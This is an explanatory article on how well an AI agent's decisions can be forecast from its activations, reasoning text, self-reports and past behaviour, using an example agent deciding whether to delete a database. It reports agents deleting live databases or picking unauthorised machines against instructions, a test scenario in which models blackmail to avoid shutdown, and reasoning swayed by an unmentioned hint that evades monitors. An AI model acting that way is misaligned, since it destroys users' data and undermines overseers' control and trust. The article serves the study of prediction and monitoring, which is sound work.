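# Limits on forecasting an AI model's decisions from its internals and self-reports

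## What it means to forecast a model's decision

Forecasting an AI model's decision means stating, before the model acts, how probable each of its possible actions is. The subject has focused on language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, because companies now also use them as agents, which run commands, edit files and send requests for a user, often with nobody reading each step. Unlike people who study human behaviour, forecasters can record every number the model computes and run it again from the same starting point. They can also question it and read the text in which it reasons. Forecasts can still be only so accurate, partly because there is chance in how the models choose, and partly because a model that reads a forecast may act differently as a result.

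### An agent and a database

Suppose a company tells a coding agent to free disk space on a server. The disk holds a database that no program seems to have opened for months. The agent can delete the database or first ask the user for permission.

The agent's decision is either to ask the user a question or to issue a delete command, and an observer can tell which from the output alone. The agent's reasons are not part of the decision, so an agent that asks because its instructions require it has made the same decision as one that asks because it could not work out what the database was for. A forecast gives each option a probability, say 0.9 for deleting and 0.1 for asking. If the agent might do something else, such as move the database to an archive, the forecaster has to list that option beforehand.

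Such cases have happened. Nolan (2025) reported that an agent from the software company Replit deleted a live database during a code freeze, despite explicit instructions not to proceed without human approval. Chandler (2026), in *AI Agent Reportedly Deletes Company’s Entire Database, Admits to Violating Guardrails*, described a similar loss at another company, where an agent from the coding tool Cursor ignored a ban on destructive commands. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), the safety report for that family of models, describes a case in which a user authorised the deletion of three virtual machines. The agent could not find machines with those names, picked three others without asking, and ran its destructive cleanup on those.

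So a written instruction to ask first does not determine what an agent will do. A forecaster also can't assume that a well-behaved agent always asks, because developers count needless questions as a fault. One test in the same system card checks for agents that seek confirmation when the task is clear and no policy calls for it. Some users take the choice away from the model, and if a setting reliably blocks the deletion, there is little left to forecast. Fortune (2026) noted that the coding agent Claude Code has settings that control when it must check with the user, though some programmers prefer to let it work alone, partly to save time.

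### How the model gets from text to an action

A language model first splits its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a list of numbers. The lists pass through a stack of layers, and each layer recomputes every token's list, drawing on the lists for earlier tokens. These lists are the model's activations, and they change with every input. The weights are numbers, fixed during training, that determine how each layer computes the lists. The weights and activations together make up the model's internals.

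The model uses the activations at the last token to compute a probability for every possible next token. The surrounding software then draws one token at random according to those probabilities (sampling), adds it to the text, and repeats the process. A setting called temperature controls how likely the draw is to pick less probable tokens. At temperature 0 the software always takes the most probable token, but the output often still varies between runs of the same prompt. Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* traces this variation to server load, because the number of requests a server processes together changes the order in which it adds numbers, which changes the rounding and sometimes which token is most probable.

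In the example, the agent's next tokens might begin a question or a delete command, but many current models write a lot before they reach that point. OpenAI trains its reasoning models to produce a long chain of thought before they respond, using reinforcement learning, which rewards successful attempts. The agent might write several hundred tokens about whether anything still uses the database and whether "free some space" covers deleting it. Each sampled token becomes part of the input for the next, so a chance remark about backups early on can change everything after it. The probability of a deletion can therefore change while the agent is reasoning, and the decision is harder to forecast before the first reasoning token than just before the command.

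### What a forecaster has to go on

The most ordinary evidence is past behaviour. For the database agent, this is a log of earlier sessions that shows how often it asked and how often it went ahead without asking. A forecast based on the log requires no theory of the agent, but its reliability depends on how closely the earlier sessions resemble the new one.

Engineers could also forecast an agent's decision from its internals. Over many sessions, they could record the activations at the moment the agent finishes reading its instructions, and note what it does next. They could then train a small classifier, called a probe, to predict from the activations which of the two outcomes will follow. *Therefore I am. I Think* (2026) used probes of this sort to predict, before a model had written any reasoning tokens, whether it would call a tool. Their accuracy was above 90% in all four combinations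 of model and benchmark.

A forecaster can also read the reasoning text. A deletion is more likely if the agent has written that the database looks abandoned and is safe to remove than if it has written that the user should confirm. OpenAI found that automated monitors with access to the chain of thought did substantially better than monitors that saw only actions, and that GPT-5.6 Sol described planned deletions more explicitly than its predecessor. Those monitors judge finished runs, whereas a forecaster has to stop reading before the action and account for influences on the outcome that the text omits.

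The last kind of evidence is self-reports, meaning anything the model states about itself. For example, someone could ask the agent in a separate conversation whether it would delete an unused database without permission. An answer about one particular situation is a self-prediction. Self-predictions would be most useful if models had privileged access, meaning that they could know more about themselves than an equally informed outsider could. Early results give little reason to assume they do. *Strangers to Themselves* (Blandfort, 2026) compared the rates of behaviour that models predicted for themselves with the rates measured in nine evaluations, and found a correlation of 0.04.

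### Why not simply run a copy?

A model is a file, so whoever holds it can copy it, give the copy exactly the same text, and observe the output as often as they like. This isn't possible with a person, for whom the four kinds of evidence would be all we had. If the engineers have the full transcript up to the critical moment and a sealed duplicate of the server, they can run the agent a hundred times and count the deletions. No probe or questionnaire is likely to predict the agent's decision better than that count. Forecasting is a real problem only when something prevents the engineers from running this test, or when the results leave the question open.

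Developers often have to forecast a model's behaviour before they have the inputs it will receive. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues used past ChatGPT conversations as a substitute. They cut each conversation off after a user's message, had an unreleased model write the next reply, and used the rate of each kind of misbehaviour in those replies as a forecast for the release. The forecast holds for traffic that resembles the sample. It will probably miss rare events, since a failure that occurs once in ten million conversations is unlikely to turn up in a simulation of one million.

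An agent's input also includes the responses to its commands. Getting those responses from a live server is risky when the model being tested might delete things. Williams and colleagues instead had a second language model simulate them. They gave this simulator the original session, the matching code, records of past commands and read-only network access. A judge model that saw a real and a simulated run side by side then mistook the simulated one for the real one 49.5% of the time, close to the 50% expected if it could not tell them apart. Without those aids, the rate was 11.6%. However, a simulated run can look real to a judge and still lack the detail that would have made the agent stop and ask.

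Running a model also costs money and takes time. *Forecasting Future Behavior as a Learning Task* (Levy, Goldberg and Stickland, 2026) measured how consistently a reasoning model answers by running it ten times on every prompt and counting how often it gave each answer. A single run can take thousands of tokens. Ten runs per prompt are affordable for a research dataset, but a safety check that repeated them before every command would make the agent ten times as expensive and much slower.

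A model's decision can also depend on chance. If ninety of a hundred copies delete the database and ten ask, the engineers know the probability well but still don't know what the next copy will do. This uncertainty sets an accuracy ceiling, which is the highest hit rate any forecaster could reach.

The remaining obstacle arises when the model learns the forecast. The hundred copies ran on a text that did not contain the result of the count. If an engineer now adds a line to the agent's instructions stating that it will delete the database with probability 0.9, the agent has a different input from the copies, and the count no longer describes its situation. A forecast is revealed if the model learns its content before deciding, and revealing it can make it false or make it true. Otherwise the forecast is hidden, even if the model suspects that somebody is making one. Nearly all the experiments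 on probes and monitors concern hidden forecasts.

### Scoring a forecast

Suppose the agent meets ten databases, deletes nine without asking, and asks about the other one. Before each decision, three forecasters state the probability that the agent will delete the database without asking. The first always answers 1. The second knows only the agent's general record and always answers 0.9. The third looks at each database before answering.

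| Case | What the agent did | Always certain | General record | Case by case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 8: scratch databases | went ahead | 1.00 | 0.90 | 0.95 |
| 9: a database named "backup" | went ahead | 1.00 | 0.90 | 0.55 |
| 10: a database of old orders | asked | 1.00 | 0.90 | 0.60 |
| Hit rate | | 90% | 90% | 90% |
| Brier score | | 0.100 | 0.090 | 0.058 |
| AUROC | | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.89 |

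The hit rate is the percentage of forecasts in which the action rated more probable is the one the agent takes. All three forecasters score 90%, including the first, who uses no evidence, because the agent goes ahead without asking in nine cases out of ten. That frequency is the base rate, and a claim that a method predicts an agent's decisions with 90% accuracy can't be interpreted without it. For an agent that asks half the time, 90% would be a strong result.

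A forecaster is calibrated if its probabilities match how often the predicted events happen. For example, the agent goes ahead in nine out of ten of the cases to which a calibrated forecaster assigns 0.9. The second forecaster is perfectly calibrated but doesn't help someone who wants to know which database to protect.

The Brier score reflects both calibration and the ability to tell cases apart. It is the average squared difference between forecast and outcome, with a deletion counted as 1 and a question as 0. Lower scores are better, and zero is perfect. The first forecaster has nine squared errors of 0 and one of 1, for a score of 0.100. The second has nine of 0.01 and one of 0.81, for a score of 0.090. The third does best because it was confident on the easy cases and doubtful on the two odd ones.

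AUROC measures only how well forecasts rank cases. It is the chance that a randomly chosen case in which the agent went ahead received a higher forecast than a randomly chosen case in which it asked, with ties counting as half. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. Here there are nine such pairs, and the third forecaster ranks eight correctly, for an AUROC of 0.89. AUROC doesn't depend on the base rate or calibration, so halving every forecast in the last column would leave it unchanged. The sample has only one case in which the agent asked, so one more misranked case would lower the AUROC by 0.11.

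The base rate can also be hard to beat with real data. Williams and colleagues compared their simulation with the assumption that each kind of misbehaviour would stay as common as it had been under the previous model. For the release of GPT-5.4, the simulation was more accurate in only 11 of 20 categories, and it was no better on the average score the team had chosen in advance. It was more useful where rates had changed by a factor of 1.5 or more. There were 11 such categories, and it had the smaller error in eight.

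Methods that use internals must also beat the text baseline, which is the accuracy a forecaster can reach from the visible text alone. The third forecaster in the table may have needed only the names of the databases, which were in the transcript. If so, a probe that reached an AUROC of 0.89 on these ten cases would have added nothing. In *Predicting Future Behaviors in Reasoning Models Enables Better Steering* (2026), a probe on activations estimated the probability of later behaviour much better than random guesses or the dataset average did. That puts the probe ahead of the base rate, but these comparisons don't test whether it predicts better than a careful reader of the text.

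How well a model's decision can be forecast from its reasoning text also depends on who reads the text. Levy and colleagues gave the same reasoning texts from a small model, Qwen3.5-2B, to two much larger models and asked how likely the small model was to repeat its answer. The rank correlation between the estimated and actual likelihoods, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation, was 0.22 for GPT-5.4 and 0.27 for Claude Opus 4.6. A copy of the small model trained for this task reached 0.74. Almost any probe of a model's internals will look good if the text baseline comes from a reader that forecasts poorly.

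### Predicting without explaining

The trained copy in that experiment returns a number without giving reasons. Researchers have usually tried to forecast a system by first explaining how it works, but Levy and colleagues set out to skip the explanation. They avoid the word "predicting", which in machine learning also describes a network producing its ordinary output. A forecaster who relies on the base rate explains even less, but may still forecast well.

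An explanation of a model's decision does not necessarily help anyone predict it. When a user questioned the Replit agent after the deletion, its output attributed the act to panic over empty query results. That explanation may or may not describe what happened in the network, but it came after the deletion. It would have helped a forecaster only if some sign of the same condition had been visible beforehand.

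Evidence from inside the network can also serve one of the two aims without serving the other. *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026) starts from the premise that outputs alone cannot show why an agent fails. It studies an agent in a simple text-based grid world and separates what the agent represents about its surroundings, which outcomes it prefers, and how the two combine into an action. Information relevant to the task could remain available in the model even when the agent acted badly. In the database case, a probe of the activations might correctly indicate that the database is still in use, and the agent might delete it anyway. The probe's reading would help explain the deletion, but it would have been wrong to forecast from it that the agent would ask first.

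## The highest accuracy any forecast can reach

An ideal forecaster would know everything about the database agent except how its random draws will fall. With the prompt, the weights and unlimited computing power, this forecaster could calculate the exact probability p that the agent will delete the database without asking. The agent does not see the forecast. Nobody with the same information can do better on average, so the ideal forecaster's scores are the accuracy ceiling.

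### A single decision

If p is 0.8, the ideal forecaster predicts a deletion every time and is right 80% of the time. A forecaster who predicted a deletion in a random 80% of runs and a question in the rest would be right in only 68% of them (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2). The highest possible accuracy for a choice between two actions is therefore the larger of p and 1 − p. With more than two actions, it is the probability of the most likely one. If an agent deletes in 50% of runs, asks in 30% and archives the data in 20%, the highest possible accuracy is 50%.

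For the Brier score, the limit is a floor rather than a ceiling. If the forecaster states a probability q, the squared error is (1 − q)² when the agent deletes and q² when it asks. The expected score is

p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = p(1 − p) + (q − p)².

The last term penalizes stating the wrong probability and is zero when q equals p. The lowest expected Brier score is therefore p(1 − p), which is 0.16 for p = 0.8. A forecaster who gave deletion a probability of 1 would average 0.20.

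Another common score, log loss, is the base-2 logarithm of 1/r, where r is the probability that the forecaster gave to what happened. It is measured in bits. With a forecast of 0.8, the loss is 0.32 bits for a deletion and 2.32 bits for a question, so the expected loss is 0.72 bits, the lowest that any forecast can achieve. This minimum is the entropy of the decision, −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p). It is 1 bit for an even coin toss and zero if the agent always does the same thing. Log loss penalizes false certainty much more heavily than the Brier score does, because it is infinite if the forecaster gave a probability of zero to what happened.

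Engineers usually evaluate forecasts across many situations. Suppose half the situations involve scratch databases, which the agent deletes with probability 0.98, and half involve old order records, which it deletes with probability 0.6.

| Situations | Forecast | Expected hit rate | Expected Brier score | Expected log loss (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All with p = 0.8 | 0.8 | 80% | 0.160 | 0.72 |
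| Scratch databases | 0.98 | 98% | 0.020 | 0.14 |
| Old order records | 0.6 | 60% | 0.240 | 0.97 |
| Half of each | 0.98 or 0.6 | 79% | 0.130 | 0.56 |
| Half of each | 0.79 for all | 79% | 0.166 | 0.74 |

The ceiling for the mixed set is 79%, the average of 98% and 60%. A forecaster who couldn't tell the two kinds of database apart would also reach 79%, because deletion is the better guess for both. Only the Brier score and the log loss can distinguish this forecaster from one who could tell them apart. If the agent deleted old order records with probability 0.4 instead, the ceiling would still be 79%, but the forecaster who couldn't tell the databases apart would drop to 69%.

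AUROC also has a ceiling. In the mixed set, the ideal forecaster reaches only about 0.79. If every situation had the same p, the ideal forecaster would give every case the same number and score 0.5. A low AUROC can therefore mean that the forecast is poor or that p varies too little between situations for any forecast to rank the cases well.

Real forecasters don't know p and have to estimate it by rerunning the model. Too few reruns make the ceiling look too high, and a single run always gives an estimate of 100%. If the agent is equally likely to choose either of two actions, the true ceiling is 50%, but the more common action makes up about 62% of ten runs on average, because most sets of ten don't split evenly.

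Some real model decisions are close to a coin toss. Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Branches*, asked the small reasoning model Qwen3-8B whether to interview a job candidate, running each prompt 100 times. For eight of the prompts, it said yes 46.3% of the time on average, with a standard deviation of 14.6 percentage points. With that average and spread, an ideal forecaster would be right at most about 65% of the time. The team chose those eight prompts because the answers varied, so the results don't represent the model's decisions in general.

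### Long tasks

An agent makes many choices in a session, such as which files to inspect and which command to run next. Suppose it makes twenty, and a forecaster has a 97% chance of being right about each, whatever happened before. The chance of being right about all twenty is 0.97²⁰, or about 54%. For a hundred choices it is about 5%.

With an average accuracy of 97%, the share of sessions forecast without error also depends on how the errors are distributed. It could be as high as 97% if they all fall in the same few sessions, or as low as 40% if no session contains more than one. Someone who only wants to know whether the database will survive also doesn't need to forecast all twenty choices correctly. The agent might check the file dates and the access log in either order and still ask the user afterwards. Compounding limits forecasts of a final decision only to the extent that the earlier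 choices affect it.

Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, collected 60,000 runs of coding agents on a benchmark of 500 real software problems, with ten runs per problem for each setup. Two runs of the same agent on the same problem often diverged within the first few percent of the text, and the small differences grew into different strategies. One agent, based on the model DeepSWE-preview, solved 34.4% of the problems on a single attempt. It solved 52.9% at least once in five attempts but only 15.5% all five times, so on 37.4% of the problems it sometimes succeeded and sometimes failed. A stronger agent, based on Devstral-2, had mixed results on 27.1%. Each outcome depends on many decisions, not one, but these figures show how much two runs can differ by chance alone.

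*Same Patient, Different Order* (2026) reports a similar test of agents on clinical tasks such as ordering a referral. The rate at which identical runs diverged rose with temperature, from 0.08 to 0.29 for a Qwen model and from 0.33 to 0.78 for a Llama model. If two runs differ 78% of the time, the most common course of action can account for at most about 47% of runs, so no forecaster could predict the course correctly more often than that. Some of the differences were slips. In three groups of five runs, the agent placed the referral in four runs and in the other wrote the order in a form the software could not read. Anyone who judges decisions from output has to allow for such errors too.

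In *The Hot Mess of AI*, Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026) examined whether models that fail tend to fail the same way each time. They usually ran each task at least 30 times and split the error into bias, the error of the model's average behaviour, and variance, the scatter of single runs around that average. They call the share of error that comes from variance "error-incoherence". It is 0 if a model always makes the same mistake and 1 if all of its error comes from inconsistency.

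Error-incoherence rose with longer reasoning and more actions. This held for science questions, coding tasks and safety questions, and for models including Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini and o4-mini. Models reason for longer about harder questions, so the team also compared runs on the same question. Runs with more reasoning than the median were more incoherent than shorter runs, though about equally accurate. Larger Qwen3 models were more consistent than smaller ones on easy questions, but on the hardest questions error-incoherence stayed level or rose as model size increased, and that trend was noisy.

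Error-incoherence and the accuracy ceiling measure different things. A model that answers correctly 99% of the time and errs at random otherwise has an error-incoherence close to 1, yet a forecaster can reach 99% accuracy by always predicting the correct answer. A model that always makes the same mistake, such as deleting the wrong database, has an error-incoherence of 0 and is perfectly predictable. On the science and general-knowledge questions, each run also had different worked examples in its prompt, so some of the variance came from the input, which a forecaster could see.

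Developers can also change the ceiling by changing the system. When Hägele and colleagues averaged several answers from o4-mini, variance fell in inverse proportion to the number of answers, while bias stayed the same. They point out that an agent usually can't do this with actions, because it can't undo them and try again. Copies of the agent could still vote before any of them acts. If eleven copies chose independently and the software followed the majority, the probability of deleting the database would rise from 0.8 to 0.988, making the outcome easier to forecast but the database less safe.

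### What activations add to the prompt

Reading the model's activations before it has sampled any tokens cannot raise a forecast's accuracy above the ceiling. The prompt and the weights determine these activations, so anyone who has both can calculate them. The ideal forecaster has already taken them into account when working out p.

In information theory, this is a case of the data-processing inequality, according to which no calculation on a piece of data can increase the information it holds about something else. Let X be the prompt, A the activations and D the decision. For fixed weights,

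I(A; D) ≤ I(X; D).

Here I is mutual information, the average number of bits by which knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about the other. The activations do not change p once a forecaster has fully accounted for the prompt and the weights.

Real forecasters have limited time, however, and activations can save them much of it. Suppose the agent's decision depends on whether a 300-page log in the prompt contains a recent connection to the database. A person might need hours to find the entry. If the network has already identified it, the activations at the last token may represent it in a form that a probe can decode in milliseconds. The probe would then predict the decision better than a hurried reader, using only information that is already in the prompt.

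The argument also assumes that the forecaster has the model's weights. A forecaster with only the prompt doesn't know how this particular model responds to it, and the activations can supply some of that information. A probe can therefore beat a text baseline without violating the inequality, because the baseline lacks information about the model or can't do the calculation.

A probe may also fall well short of the ceiling. At the end of the prompt, the model has not yet done the reasoning on which its decision may depend, and its activations may not yet represent p in a form the probe can read. To find p exactly, the ideal forecaster would have to consider every reasoning text the model might write and the probability of each.

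### What the reasoning text adds

Once the model begins to sample, its text records the results of random draws, which the prompt and weights do not contain. Suppose the agent deletes the database with probability 0.8 overall. In a quarter of runs, it writes early on that it can find no backup, and the probability of deletion drops to 0.35. In the other runs, the probability rises to 0.95, so the average is still 0.8. A forecaster who waits until this point can predict that the agent will ask a question instead in the runs with the remark, and will be right 65% of the time. Predicting deletion in the other runs will be right 95% of the time. The highest possible accuracy across all runs therefore rises from 80% to 87.5%.

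In the runs with the remark, the highest accuracy the forecaster can reach falls from 80% to 65%. Additional text can make an individual case harder to predict, but it can't lower the highest possible accuracy on average.

*Forking Fast* (Bigelow, Zur and colleagues, 2026) measured how these probabilities change as a model reasons. It used a method from *Forking Paths in Neural Text Generation* (2024), in which researchers cut off a single reasoning text at each token or sentence, have the model complete it many times from there, and record how often each final answer appears. The study drew 200 completions for every likely next token, using two 8-billion-parameter models and 100 multiple-choice questions.

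The probability of each answer stayed flat or drifted slowly over long stretches, then changed abruptly at a few "forking points", sometimes after a single token. Estimates from only a few completions per position jumped everywhere, mostly because of sampling noise, which shrank inversely with the square root of the number of completions. If agents behave similarly, a forecaster who reads along will learn most from a few places in the text. However, completions in the study ran to at most 1,536 tokens, so the results may not carry over to long sessions with tools.

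Macar and colleagues found a more gradual pattern when they gave a model questions with a hint that favoured a wrong answer. They selected reasoning texts that reached the hinted answer without mentioning the hint, moved the opening of each text to a prompt without the hint, and had the model finish it 100 times. The more of the text they moved, the more often the model gave the hinted answer, usually without a sudden jump. The hint had therefore influenced the reasoning, along with chance, even though no sentence mentioned it.

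The sentences in a model's reasoning that seem to reveal the most about its motives may not be the ones that most affect its decision. The same team studied a fictional scenario in which reasoning models blackmail someone to avoid being shut down. When the researchers resampled the text so that statements about self-preservation never appeared, the rate of blackmail barely changed. Sentences in which the model planned its next step had a larger effect.

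### Variation at temperature zero

At temperature 0, p is in principle either 0 or 1, so the ceiling is 100%. Thinking Machines measured how much rounding still makes the output vary. It sent the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" to a large Qwen3 model 1,000 times and received 80 different texts. All 1,000 responses began with the same 102 tokens, then 992 continued with "Queens, New York" and eight with "New York City".

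The most common of the 80 texts appeared 78 times, so a forecaster trying to name the complete text would have been right at most 7.8% of the time. For the 103rd token alone, the highest possible accuracy was 99.2%. How predictable a model is therefore depends on which outputs count as the same decision. For the database agent, asking the user is one decision, however the question is worded.

Rounding matters most when two tokens are almost equally probable. Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, ran four models at temperature 0 on twelve combinations of chip type, number of chips and batch size. In one example, the probabilities were 49.75% for "know" and 43.91% for "have" on one setup, but 46.64% for "know" and 46.65% for "have" on another. Such narrow gaps were common in reasoning models, and one changed token early on could lead to a different chain of thought.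 The accuracy of one 7-billion-parameter reasoning model on a mathematics competition had a standard deviation across the twelve setups of 9 percentage points with the usual 16-bit number format and zero with a more precise 32-bit format.

Bjarnason and colleagues found that coding agents' scores also vary from run to run, and that setting the temperature to 0 did not make them any steadier. An agent based on Qwen3-32B solved between 19.8% and 25.2% of the problems in each of ten supposedly deterministic runs.

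Activations depend almost entirely on the prompt and the weights, but these rounding effects make them depend slightly on what else the server is processing. Activations from the actual run could therefore, in principle, show which option will win a near-tie when the prompt can't.

Engineers can remove this variation, but doing so slows the model down. Thinking Machines rewrote the calculations so that they no longer depended on the number of simultaneous requests, and all 1,000 texts came out identical. In a separate speed test, the time for a batch of requests rose from 26 to 42 seconds. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes a similar system with an average slowdown of about 34%. The system also lets users get repeatable output above temperature 0 by setting a seed, the number that fixes the sequence of random draws.

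The ceiling depends on what information the forecaster has. A decision with a ceiling of 80% for someone with the prompt and weights can have a ceiling of 100% for someone who also has the seed, because the seed removes the chance from sampling. For an agent, the commands would also have to return the same results. But the obvious way to use the seed is to run the model and see what it does, and whether there is a quicker way is a question about computation.

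### What no program can predict

In the 1930s, Alan Turing proved that no program can solve the halting problem, which is to determine, for every program and input, whether the program will eventually stop or run forever. This limit also applies to forecasting what agents that run code will do. Suppose a user tells an agent to run a script and delete the database when the script finishes. If the agent always follows instructions, forecasting whether it will ever delete the database means determining whether the script stops. A method that was right about every such script would solve the halting problem, so no such method can exist.

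Rice's theorem extends this to nearly all questions about what programs compute. If some programs have a property of input-output behaviour and others lack it, such as ever answering "yes", no method can correctly determine for every program whether it has that property. The theorem doesn't cover questions about a program's text, such as its length, or about what it does within a fixed number of steps. A method can also still be right about a particular program, or about millions of them.

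The halting problem and Rice's theorem depend on there being infinitely many cases and no time limit, so neither applies to a language model on its own. Its weights don't change, its context holds a limited number of tokens, and it does a limited amount of calculation for each one. If developers cap the length of its output, it always stops, so a forecaster with the prompt and the seed can run it to the end. In principle, someone could make a table of every possible prompt and the model's response to it. The table would be finite, although nobody will ever make it, because a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows 10⁵⁰⁰⁰ prompts of 1,000 tokens.

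An agent with tools may not have these limits. If it can store notes on a disk that never fills up, read them back and continue indefinitely, it can carry out any calculation that a computer can, so the halting problem fully applies to it. Real disks fill up, however, and engineers can set a deadline. *A Turing test for free will* (Lloyd, 2013) makes the problem finite by counting a decider's failure to answer within a fixed number of steps as a "no". *Free agency and determinism* (2021), discussing Lloyd's argument, notes that a program can then predict every decision. The database agent's engineers can similarly ask whether it will delete the database within an hour. A complete simulation would answer that question, but it might take an hour or more.

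### Forecasting faster than the model runs

Lloyd, a physicist, also argues that no general method can predict every decision faster than the decider makes it. He adapts a 1965 proof by Juris Hartmanis and Richard Stearns.

Suppose a forecasting program F could take any program and any input and correctly report, within T steps, whether the program answers "yes" within T steps. A programmer could then write another program, g, that uses F. When g receives the description of a program, it runs F to find out how that program responds to its own description, and then gives the opposite answer. Since F needs no more than T steps, g needs only about T steps as well. If g receives its own description, F has to report what g will answer, and g then answers the opposite. F is therefore wrong about g, which contradicts the assumption that it is always right. Any method that is right about every program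 must take longer than T steps for some of them. (A rigorous version also has to count the few extra steps that g needs to reverse the answer.)

Lloyd's proof shows that any method that works for every program and never makes a mistake must sometimes be slow. It doesn't support the stronger conclusions he sometimes draws, such as that anyone who wants to know a decision must put in at least as much effort as the decider. A method can be fast if it handles only some programs or is occasionally wrong. Lloyd gives the example of a thermostat, whose behaviour any more capable system can fully predict. He also accepts that every approximate method must fail in some cases, but that better ones can fail less often.

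Some decisions probably have no shortcut. Suppose a user tells the agent to put a file through a cryptographic scrambling function ten million times in succession, and to delete the database if the final result is even. If the agent follows the instruction exactly, its decision isn't random, but cryptographers know of no way to find the result without doing all ten million steps. A forecaster who can do them in time will reach 100% accuracy, and otherwise the limit is 50%.

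An agent's decision to delete a database rarely depends on instructions like that. An agent that has just read "never delete anything without my approval" will probably ask first, and one that is looking at a folder of temporary files will probably delete them. A forecaster can get such cases right without retracing the agent's reasoning. If the agent writes 2,000 tokens before it acts, it must run its network about 2,000 times in sequence, whereas a probe at the end of the prompt needs only the computation for the prompt. The forecasters trained by Levy and colleagues likewise need only one pass over a finished run to estimate whether its answer would recur. If a probe reaches 75% accuracy on decisions where the ceiling is 80%, gaining the remaining five points might take thousands of times as much computation.

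Lloyd gives an example from his own life. For years, he and his wife went to the same restaurant in Santa Fe, where he studied the menu at length and felt he might order anything. He always chose the half plate of chile rellenos, and his wife knew he would before he had made up his mind.

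## What past behaviour can and cannot settle

Lloyd's wife could predict his order because the restaurant and its menu stayed the same. If the price of chile rellenos had doubled, his past orders would have been less useful for predicting his next one. He might have chosen the dish for its taste or its low price, and both explanations fit every order he had placed.

A forecaster with a log of an agent's earlier sessions has the same problem. In *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) worked out how much a forecaster can establish from such a log about the agent's decisions once its surroundings change. They derived their results mathematically and did not test them on language models.

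### Two explanations for one record

Suppose 40% of the databases in an agent's past sessions were tagged "unused". When the agent deleted a tagged database, the user was satisfied 95% of the time, compared with 20% for an untagged one. Asking first satisfied 60% of users, whether or not the database was tagged. Through trial and error, the agent settled on deleting tagged databases and asking about the rest. The engineers now tag every database on the server and tell the agent they have done so.

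The agent's next action depends on how it explains the tag's past success. Perhaps the tag triggers an automatic backup, so a mistaken deletion does no harm. Or perhaps administrators used to add the tag only after checking that nobody needed the database, in which case the new tags don't show that deletion is safe.

| Share of users satisfied | Tagged, in the past | Untagged, in the past | After the engineers tag everything |
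|---|---|---|---|
| Asking | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| Deleting, if the tag triggers a backup | 95% | 20% | 95% |
| Deleting, if the tag was only a sign | 95% | 20% | 50% |

The 50% is the average over all databases (0.4 × 95% + 0.6 × 20%). An agent that acts on the backup explanation will now delete everything, and one that acts on the other explanation will ask. We can't tell from the log which kind of agent this is, because both would have produced it.

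### Structural causal models

Bellot and colleagues describe such explanations with structural causal models, which the computer scientist Judea Pearl developed. Each model has four parts, written M = ⟨V, U, F, P⟩. V is the set of observed variables, and U is the set of hidden ones. F contains a function for each observed variable that calculates its value from other variables, and no variable can depend on itself, even indirectly. P gives the probabilities of the hidden variables' values. Once those values are drawn, the functions determine the values of the observed variables.

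In the example, the observed variables are the tag Z, the decision D and the user's satisfaction Y. One hidden variable is whether anyone still needs the database. In the backup model, satisfaction depends on the tag itself. In the other model, the hidden variable affects both the tag and satisfaction, and the tag has no effect of its own.

The intervention do(Z = 1) replaces the function for Z with the constant 1 and leaves the other functions alone. This differs from observing that Z is 1. If administrators tag only unused databases, a tag is evidence that a database is unused, but it stops being evidence if somebody tags every database. Bellot and colleagues use the term shifts, written σ, for more general changes that can replace a function with any other or alter the probabilities of hidden variables.

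### What the observer assumes

The paper uses one causal model, M, for the real environment and another, M̂, for the agent's world model. M̂ only has to fit the agent's behaviour, so it need not correspond to any particular part of the network. The agent chooses the decision with the highest expected utility according to M̂, where utility is a variable Y that ranges from 0 to 1.

Bellot and colleagues also assume that the agent is grounded, meaning that M̂ gives the correct probabilities for the results of every decision in the original environment. They assume the observer knows these probabilities too, from unlimited data. This requires the agent to have sometimes tried each decision in every kind of situation. If it had never deleted an untagged database, the 20% in the table would be missing.

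Many world models may fit the same data. In each of them, the agent's preference gap between decisions d and d∗ is

Δ(d > d∗) = E[Y | do(σ, d), c] − E[Y | do(σ, d∗), c].

Here E is the average M̂ predicts, and c is the context the agent sees before it chooses. The agent prefers d if the gap is positive. For deleting over asking, the gap is +0.35 in the backup model and −0.10 in the other model.

An agent is weakly predictable if the observer can rule out at least one decision because it is not the best one in any world model that fits the data. It is strongly predictable if the observer can rule out all decisions but one. With only two options, weak and strong predictability are the same. If the agent could also archive the database, an observer might be able to rule out deletion without knowing which of the other two options the agent would choose, which may be enough for a safety engineer.

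### The main inequality

The paper's first theorem covers interventions that set Z to a fixed value z. The agent is weakly predictable if and only if there are two decisions d and d∗ for which

E_d[Y | c, z] P_d(c, z) / N_d − (E_d∗[Y | c, z] P_d∗(c, z) + 1 − P_d∗(z)) / N_d∗ > 0,

where N_d stands for P_d(c, z) + 1 − P_d(z).

If this holds, the observer can rule out d∗. P_d(z) is the probability, in the original environment, that Z has the value z when the agent takes decision d. P_d(c, z) is the probability that Z has the value z and the agent sees context c, and E_d[Y | c, z] is the average utility when both happen. The terms with d∗ are defined the same way for decision d∗.

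The intervention changes nothing in cases where Z would have been z anyway, so the record still applies to them. For the remaining share, 1 − P_d(z), the record shows only what happened when Z had another value. In those cases, the first fraction uses the worst possible utility for d, 0, and the second uses the best possible utility for d∗, 1. If the value for d is still higher, d is better than d∗ in every world model that fits the record. The denominators convert the totals into averages over cases in which the agent sees c.

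In the database example, the agent sees only the tag, so both denominators equal 1. After the change, deleting would satisfy at least 0.4 × 0.95 = 38% of users, and asking would satisfy at most 0.4 × 0.6 + 0.6 = 84%. The advantage of deleting over asking could therefore be as low as −0.46 or, by the same method, as high as 0.74, so the observer can't rule out either decision.

If 80% of past databases had carried the tag, deleting would satisfy at least 76% of users and asking at most 68%, so an observer could be sure that the agent would delete. An observer could be sure of this whenever more than about 74% of past databases had carried the tag, because tagging the rest would then be a small enough change.

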